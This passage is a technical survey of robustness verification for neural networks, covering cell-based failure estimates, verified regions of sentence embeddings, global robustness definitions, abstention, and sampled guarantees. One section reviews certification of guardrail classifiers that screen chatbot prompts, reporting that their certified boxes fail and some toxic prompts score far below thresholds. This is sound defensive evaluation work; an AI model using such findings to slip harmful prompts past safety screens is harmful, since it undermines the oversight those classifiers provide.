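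If a certificate covers a whole cell and every input in the cell has the certified class as its true label, the cell's failure rate in this sum is exactly zero. If the certificate covers only part of the cell, Zhao and colleagues suggest a conservative estimate based on the covered share. With two input dimensions, a certified square nine tenths as wide as its cell covers 81% of it, so the failure rate is at most 19% if inputs are spread evenly. With 3,072 dimensions, a region nine tenths as wide covers about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the cell, and the bound is practically 100%. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues estimated failure rates by random sampling instead.

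They tested the method on three artificial problems with two inputs each, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Error on the test set | Mean failure rate, all cells equal | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example, 62,500 cells | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
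| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample of expected use. The test error and the weighted estimate should then agree, apart from sampling error, because both estimate the chance of an error on the next input. On the sparse data, the two estimates differ by a factor of almost ten.

The treatment of empty cells probably explains much of this gap. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method uses the class the network predicts most often there as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, its estimated failure rate there is therefore zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this approach requires the network to do better than random guessing in every cell. The gap is smallest for the dense data, as expected if empty cells caused it.

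On CIFAR-10 the estimate is instead too high, at nearly three times the test error. The method assumes that inputs are spread evenly within each small region, so it counts errors on slightly noisy images that a camera might rarely produce. To make the method workable at this size, Zhao and colleagues used another network to compress each image to 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into cells and examined only the 23,000 most probable ones. At 6.74 seconds per cell, this took about 43 hours of computing.

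The upper confidence limits published for the artificial problems assume that the estimates for different cells are independent. For the main example, the published limit is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. But the published variance of 0.000004 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, which would put the limit at about 0.9%. The published limit seems to come from adding a multiple of the variance instead of the standard deviation, unless the variance column actually lists standard deviations.

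Zhao and colleagues describe a simplified version of their method that takes an unweighted average of the results around the test images. If each result is a certificate that either holds or fails, this average is the certified accuracy. The full method can in principle adjust for a known change in how the network is used, but it requires a label for every cell and an estimate of each cell's probability, both of which are hard to obtain for images.

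### Regions of sentences

The difference between volume and probability is especially clear in language, because most points in the space that a verifier examines correspond to no sentence. A program called an embedding turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a classifier takes as input. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues verify classifiers that recognise certain requests, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. Users can phrase this question in many ways, so a certificate is useful only if its region contains phrasings that the developers haven't seen.

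Casadio and colleagues therefore report two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the classifier always returns the intended class. Generalisability is the share of a separate set of sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions, which is the same kind of count as the held-out estimate for images. Small balls around known sentences are easy to verify but contain few or no other sentences, and enlarging them to contain more makes them harder to verify.

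To improve both measures, Casadio and colleagues choose regions according to meaning. They generate variations of a sentence with spelling mistakes, changed words or new phrasing, and draw the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The box is long in the directions where the variations differ and narrow in the others. They also rotate the axes to fit the sentences more tightly. These boxes were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls, partly because of their size and partly their shape.

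Generalisability depends on which sentences one counts. Casadio and colleagues use a program to generate theirs from sentences in the dataset, so the measure shows how well the regions cover the kinds of variation the program produces. The regions could cover a smaller share of the questions that real users ask.

A box may also contain sentences that belong to another class. For example, a language model prompted to rephrase a question about whether the user is talking to a human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If the embedding of this sentence lies in a verified box, the certificate guarantees that the network misclassifies it. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting how often this happens alongside the other two measures.

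In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) apply similar boxes to guardrail classifiers, which screen the messages a chatbot receives or produces. They trained three classifiers from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each turns a prompt into a list of numbers x and flags it as harmful if w·x + b is above a threshold. Because this last step is linear, a single calculation gives the minimum of w·x + b over a box. It uses the lowest value in the box for each number with a positive weight and the highest for each number with a negative weight. If the minimum is above the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box.

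To measure coverage, Kezins and colleagues drew a box around 9,900 toxic prompts and tested it on 100 others. The box contained 83% of the new prompts for GPT-2 but 23% for Llama. Splitting the prompts into clusters and drawing a box around each raised Llama's coverage to at most 28%.

Kezins and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model spreads harmful prompts over a wider and more scattered region, but the number of dimensions alone could explain much of the difference. A new value drawn from the same distribution as n earlier values lies between their smallest and largest with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 99.98% for n = 9,900. A prompt is inside the box only if this holds in every dimension. If the dimensions were independent, the probability would be about 86% for the 768 dimensions of the standard small GPT-2 and 44% for Llama's 4,096. Llama's actual coverage is lower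 still, so its prompts may also be scattered, or the rotated axes may fit the original prompts too closely.

None of the boxes passed verification, whether Kezins and colleagues used one box or several. A single box around all the prompts was bound to fail, because a box that contains a misclassified prompt can't be certified, and some of the known toxic prompts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below every threshold. Running the classifier on those prompts was enough to find these errors without verification.

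Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the toxic prompts and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. At the threshold that best balanced missed prompts against false alarms, the shares were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These are probabilities under the fitted distributions, which may not match real prompts. At the same threshold, the Llama classifier flagged all 100 toxic prompts in its evaluation set, which would be extremely unlikely if it missed a fifth of such prompts.

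The certificates cover only the final linear step, not the language model that produces its input. A point in a box may not correspond to any prompt, and Kezins and colleagues can't convert a counterexample back into text to find out. The boxes also cover only the kinds of harm found in the prompts used to build them, all of which concerned toxic language.

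## Robustness defined over all inputs

Developers can't cover the space of images with certified regions, but they could try to prove one statement about all inputs at once. The simplest candidate requires the property in a robustness certificate to hold everywhere, for some fixed distance r above zero:

for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r, f(x') = f(x).

Only a constant classifier is robust at every input. Researchers have therefore weakened this requirement by letting the classifier abstain, considering only confident predictions, or allowing a small probability of failure.

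### Why only a constant classifier is robust everywhere

Take any two images a and b, and divide the straight line between them into N equal steps, with N large enough that no step is longer than r. The points on the line are

xₖ = a + (k/N)(b − a), for k = 0, 1, …, N.

Neighbouring points are at most r apart, so the statement implies f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(x_N). Therefore f(a) = f(b). Since a and b could be any two images, f is constant.

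No two images are more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so at a radius of 8/255, a chain of 32 steps is enough to get from any picture of a frog to any picture of a truck. The images in between are blends that no camera would produce, but robustness over all inputs covers them too.

A second proof works in any connected space, meaning one that cannot be split into two non-empty open sets. Suppose every input has some positive radius within which the prediction is constant. Let A be the set of inputs that f assigns to a class it uses at least once, and B the set of all other inputs. Each set contains a small ball around each of its points, so both are open. Since A is non-empty, B must be empty, so f is constant. The radius can vary between inputs, so this proof shows that every non-constant classifier has at least one input with no such radius.

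Image files store only 256 levels per number, so the images don't form a connected space. If r is smaller than one level, each ball contains a single storable image, and every network is trivially robust at every input. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) points out that the impossibility returns once r is at least one level, because a chain of images can then move one level at a time.

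Real photographs may also form separate groups. If images of different classes are more than 2r apart, a classifier can be robust at every real image, by Yang and colleagues' theorem on separated classes. The impossibility result applies when robustness is required at every point of the cube, rather than only at images a camera will take.

### The critique of certification

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this result that much of the research on certification rests on a mistake. In their example, a linear classifier with one input is trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0, and 0.7 and 1 in class 1. It classifies all five correctly, and its predicted class changes at about 0.6946. The nearest training point is 0.0054 away, so testing only the training points would show the classifier to be robust at any smaller radius, although it isn't robust at any radius at 0.6946.

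They apply the same reasoning to Cohen and colleagues' definition, under which a classifier is certifiably robust if one can easily obtain a guarantee around "any input x". No useful classifier meets this definition if every guarantee must have a positive radius. They also criticise the yearly verification contest, which tests networks on randomly chosen images. They call any result there that indicates a network is robust "necessarily incorrect".

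The first objection is right about the wording of the definition but doesn't affect the method, because randomized smoothing gives each input its own radius and abstains if no class has a proven majority. The second objection goes too far, because a verdict in the contest concerns one image and one radius. A fragile input elsewhere doesn't contradict that verdict, which would be incorrect only as a claim about the whole network.

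Izza and Marques-Silva consider the objection that fragile inputs may be rare in the distribution that real inputs come from. They reply that researchers estimate this distribution from a negligible part of the input space, that it makes some inputs unlikely but not impossible, and that it can drift. These are good reasons not to treat a sampled result as an absolute guarantee, but certified accuracy already allows for failures. If inputs to their example classifier were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1.1% would lie within 0.0054 of the point where the class changes. The classifier would be stable at that radius on the other 98.9%, even though it is not stable at any positive radius around that point.

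They also searched for fragile inputs in five networks. They ran two copies of each network side by side and used Marabou, a complete verifier, to look for two nearby inputs with different predicted classes. For three of the networks, it found such a pair at every ℓ∞ distance tried, down to 0.001, in under a minute each time. For the other two, both convolutional, it reached the one-hour limit. The proof already guarantees that such pairs exist. The search did not require them to look like real images, so the experiment is not evidence of how often they would occur in deployment.

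Katz et al., who developed Reluplex, avoid the impossibility by limiting how far the scores can move when the input changes by at most r. A non-constant network can satisfy this limit, but Izza and Marques-Silva object that the predicted class can change even when the scores barely move.

### Abstaining between classes

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, let the classifier return an extra output, ⊥, which means that it declines to name a class. They call a classifier F globally robust at distance r if

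for all x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ r, either F(x₁) = F(x₂) or at least one of them is ⊥.

A chain of short steps from a frog to a truck must now include at least one image on which the classifier abstains. For the linear classifier with boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, abstaining at every point within 0.5 of the line is enough for r = 1.

For a neural network, a Lipschitz bound determines when to abstain. Let Kᵢ be a bound on how fast the score of class i can change, so that moving the input by a distance s changes that score by at most Kᵢs. If the network predicts class j with scores y₁, y₂ and so on, Leino and colleagues compute

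y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)s over all classes i other than j.

To compute y⊥, the network takes each class other than the top class j, adds to its score the most that score could rise and the most that yⱼ could fall, and keeps the largest result. It returns class j only if yⱼ is larger than y⊥. With top scores of 3.1 and 1.7 and both bounds equal to 1, s = 0.5 gives y⊥ = 2.7, so the network returns j. With s = 0.8, y⊥ is 3.3 and it abstains.

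Setting s = r/2 gives global robustness at distance r. Suppose the network answers on two inputs that are at most r apart. Their midpoint is within r/2 of each input, and both predictions are stable over that distance. The underlying network must therefore give the midpoint the same class as each input, so the two predictions agree.

The midpoint argument works with any sound certifier. Leino and colleagues note that their definition amounts to running a certifier at radius r/2 on each input and releasing only the predictions that pass. Global robustness with abstention therefore means certifying every answer at run time. Developers can't certify some inputs in advance and skip the check on others.

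Lipschitz bounds make the check fast because developers compute them once, after training. Checking the whole CIFAR-10 test set took 0.4 seconds, compared with about ten hours for randomized smoothing. Training also has to keep the bounds small. Leino and colleagues treat ⊥ as a class that is never the right label, so the loss increases whenever the network abstains on a training image. The bound was 15.8 for their CIFAR-10 network and over ten million for a network with ordinary training.

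*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* acknowledges that a classifier that always abstains also satisfies its definition. The guarantee covers every possible input but gives no information about how often the classifier returns an answer, which has to be measured on a test set. With s = 36/255, the paper's CIFAR-10 network gave a correct answer on 58.4% of the test images and abstained or was wrong on the rest. With abstention switched off, it was correct on 77.0%. Later Lipschitz networks have raised the share answered correctly with abstention on to 81.7%, but this is still an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error.

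The definition also allows an attacker to turn an answer into an abstention, though not into a different answer, with a change smaller than r. If a person has to handle each abstention, an attacker could overload them by causing many abstentions.

### Robustness for confident predictions

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require stability only where the network is confident. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns the class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of these numbers is the confidence, conf(x). For a threshold κ, their property for numerical inputs is

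for all x and x' with ‖x' − x‖ ≤ r, if conf(x) > κ, then f(x') = f(x).

The network may change its answer anywhere, provided that its confidence is at most κ at every input within r of the change.

A counterexample is a pair of inputs, so the verifier has to consider both at once. Athavale and colleagues duplicate the network, give x to one copy and x' to the other, and pass the combined network to Marabou. Marabou doesn't support the exponentials in softmax, so they approximate the function with 35 straight segments. Their bound on the error is 0.01 with two classes but about 0.5 with ten. With ten classes, a guarantee for predictions above 99% confidence would therefore require a proof covering all predictions with an approximate confidence above about 0.5.

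The experiments used networks of up to 50 neurons to predict credit risk, income, reoffending and success in the bar exam from four tables of personal data. For the credit network, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75. For the other three, it proved robustness at thresholds above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

The easy proofs may not be a good sign, because a network that is robust in this sense at a threshold of 0.5 or slightly above makes little use of its numerical inputs. With two classes, as in the income data, the confidence is never below 0.5, so a threshold of exactly 0.5 excludes only ties. The impossibility proof then applies again, and once the categorical inputs are fixed, the network must return the same class for all values of the numerical ones. At a threshold slightly above 0.5, the network must either do the same or have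 very low confidence in a wide zone around each change of class.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence by the gap between the network's two highest scores. They look for the lowest confidence threshold at which the network is robust, rather than testing a given one. Their program encodes two copies of the network as an optimisation problem and tightens upper and lower bounds on that threshold for up to three hours. It handled image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. It also covers rotations, shifts and changes of brightness, which ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls describe poorly.

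The table gives some of the thresholds proved sufficient on MNIST, averaged over pairs of classes. All values are percentages of the highest confidence the network can reach on any input.

| Network | Change to the image | Sufficient confidence | Highest confidence in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, adversarial training | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 58% | 73% |
| 100 neurons, adversarial training | ℓ∞, up to 0.1 | 81% | 73% |
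| 2,077 neurons | ℓ∞, up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 neurons | Rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% |

In the second and fourth rows, the threshold is higher than the network's confidence on any image in the dataset. The guarantee is true, but for a typical pair of classes it applies to none of the digits.

The thresholds are this high because the property covers every possible input, including noise. For the smaller network at 0.1, the lowest valid threshold is at least 80%, so some input with about that much confidence changes class. Of the dataset's 70,000 images, the most confident one that the researchers managed to push into another class had a confidence of 42%. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen would prefer to consider only meaningful images, but they note that these generally have no formal description.

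### A guarantee from random samples

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, use random samples from the data distribution to avoid both the noise images and the limit on network size. In return, they accept a small probability of failure. Let rad(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different predicted class. They bound

P(rad(X) < r, given that conf(X) ≥ κ),

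where X is a random input from the data distribution. This is the share of confident predictions that are not stable out to distance r.

The method plots each sampled input as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and radius on the vertical axis. The failures for a given r and κ are the points in the lower right corner, with radius below r and confidence of at least κ.

A set of points is an ε-net if it has at least one point in every corner with probability ε or more, where ε is a probability rather than a distance. If the sample is an ε-net, any corner with no sampled points has probability below ε. If at least a fraction p_min of all inputs reach confidence κ, the fraction of failures among those inputs is then below ε/p_min.

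The required sample size depends on how flexible the corners are, not on how many values an input has, because every input becomes a point in the plane, whether it started with five numbers or 150,528. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the corners can pick out every subset. The VC dimension here is 2 because, given any three points, no corner can pick out just the one with the largest radius and the one with the lowest confidence. Any corner that contains those two also contains the third.

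Apart from a negligible term, a sample of size s is large enough if

s ≥ (2 / (ε ln 2)) × (ln(2/δ) + 2 ln(2s)),

where δ is the allowed chance that the whole guarantee is false. Blohm and colleagues set ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = p_min = 0.01, which requires 989,534 samples. With 99% confidence, fewer than 1% of the predictions above the threshold are then unstable at distance r, for every r and κ whose corner is empty. The threshold must also be low enough for the sample to show that at least 1% of inputs reach it.

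Most of these samples are needed only so that developers can choose r and κ after seeing the results. If they fix both in advance, a simpler calculation is enough. If the corner had probability 10⁻⁴ or more, the chance of seeing no failure in n samples would be at most (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at about n = 46,000, less than a twentieth of 989,534.

The number can be lower still, because only the confident inputs matter. If 1% of them failed, the chance of seeing no failure among 459 would be 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. Collecting 459 confident inputs takes about 46,000 draws if 1% of inputs reach the threshold, but about 920 if half do. If a few fail, a binomial confidence interval still bounds the failure rate.

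### Results and limits of the sampled guarantee

Blohm and colleagues ran 230 trials on 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. In each trial they derived the guarantee from one set of images and checked it on 10,000 test images. The results were consistent with the guarantee in 211 trials. In the worst trial, 1.7% of confident predictions failed, above the guaranteed limit of 1%.

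With δ = 0.01, one would expect at most two or three of the 230 guarantees to be false, but 19 were. Some of these violations may be due to chance, because only about 100 test images remain at the highest thresholds, so two failures are enough to exceed 1%. Blohm and colleagues also trace several violations to particular sets of validation images that may have been unrepresentative.

To reach 989,534 samples, the researchers drew repeatedly from a held-out fifth of the training images (12,000 for MNIST and 10,000 for CIFAR-10) and added random noise each time. The samples were therefore not independent draws from the data distribution, and each CIFAR-10 image appeared about 99 times. The noisy copies give little information about kinds of image missing from the original 10,000. A kind that makes up one in 10,000 images has a 37% chance of being missing.

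The runs with 989,534 samples also used an attack instead of a proof. The attack takes many small steps from each image and records the distance to the first adversarial example it finds. A closer one may exist, so the recorded radius can be too large. These runs therefore only bound how often this attack succeeds within distance r. The runs that used proofs, by bound propagation, covered only MNIST networks. They used 31,635 samples and a weaker limit of 5%, and 78 of those 80 trials were consistent with the guarantee.

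Blohm and colleagues prove a version of the guarantee for samples from a different distribution. Let Λ be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The share of failures among confident predictions is then below

(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ).

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and p_min = 0.01, a distance of Λ = 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to

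0.0011 / 0.009 ≈ 12%.

At Λ = 0.005, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no information, so a change in one input out of 200 can remove the guarantee.

A barely visible change to every image, such as brightening them all by one level, can also bring the total variation Λ close to 1, although it is a small shift under the movement bounds discussed earlier. The noise in these experiments produces pixel values that image files can't store, so Λ between the noisy and the original images is practically 1 and the theorem gives no bound. The proof also works under a weaker condition, that the radii and confidences of the two sets of images have nearly the same joint distribution. This is plausible for small amounts of noise, but developers would have to check it.

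### What correctness requires

None of these guarantees involves the true labels, so none of them can establish that a network is correct. Suppose a developer takes a ten-class network with 95% accuracy and shifts its answers by one place, so that it returns "truck" where it used to return "ship". Every radius and confidence stays the same, and the network abstains on the same inputs. The guarantees therefore hold with the same numbers, even though the network's accuracy is now at most 5%.

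Checking that a network is correct on unaltered inputs requires a random sample with labels. Blohm and colleagues' method could be adapted by giving every misclassified input a radius of zero. The required sample size would stay the same, since each input is still a point in the plane, and the result would bound the share of confident predictions that are either unstable or wrong. For a confidence threshold fixed in advance, 459 labelled images above it, all correct and stable, would give 99% confidence that this share is below 1%. Labelling would be the main expense, and if the sample contained even one confident error, the developers would have to use a binomial interval instead.

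Correctness on altered inputs also depends on whether the true label changes nearby. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines a separate risk, the probability that an input is correctly classified and far from any change in the prediction but within r of a change in the true label. Estimating this risk requires human judgements of altered images, like those for the hand-edited digits. The paper instead draws inputs from a probabilistic program, a model of each class that experts design to generate realistic examples far from the true class boundaries. The results then apply to the images the program generates, and extending them to photographs requires evidence that the generated images resemble photographs.

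To prove that a network is correct on all inputs, we would need to define the right answer for every input. The original tables for the aircraft systems do this, at least at the grid points. No such definition exists for photographs, and most points in the cube are noise images with no true label.
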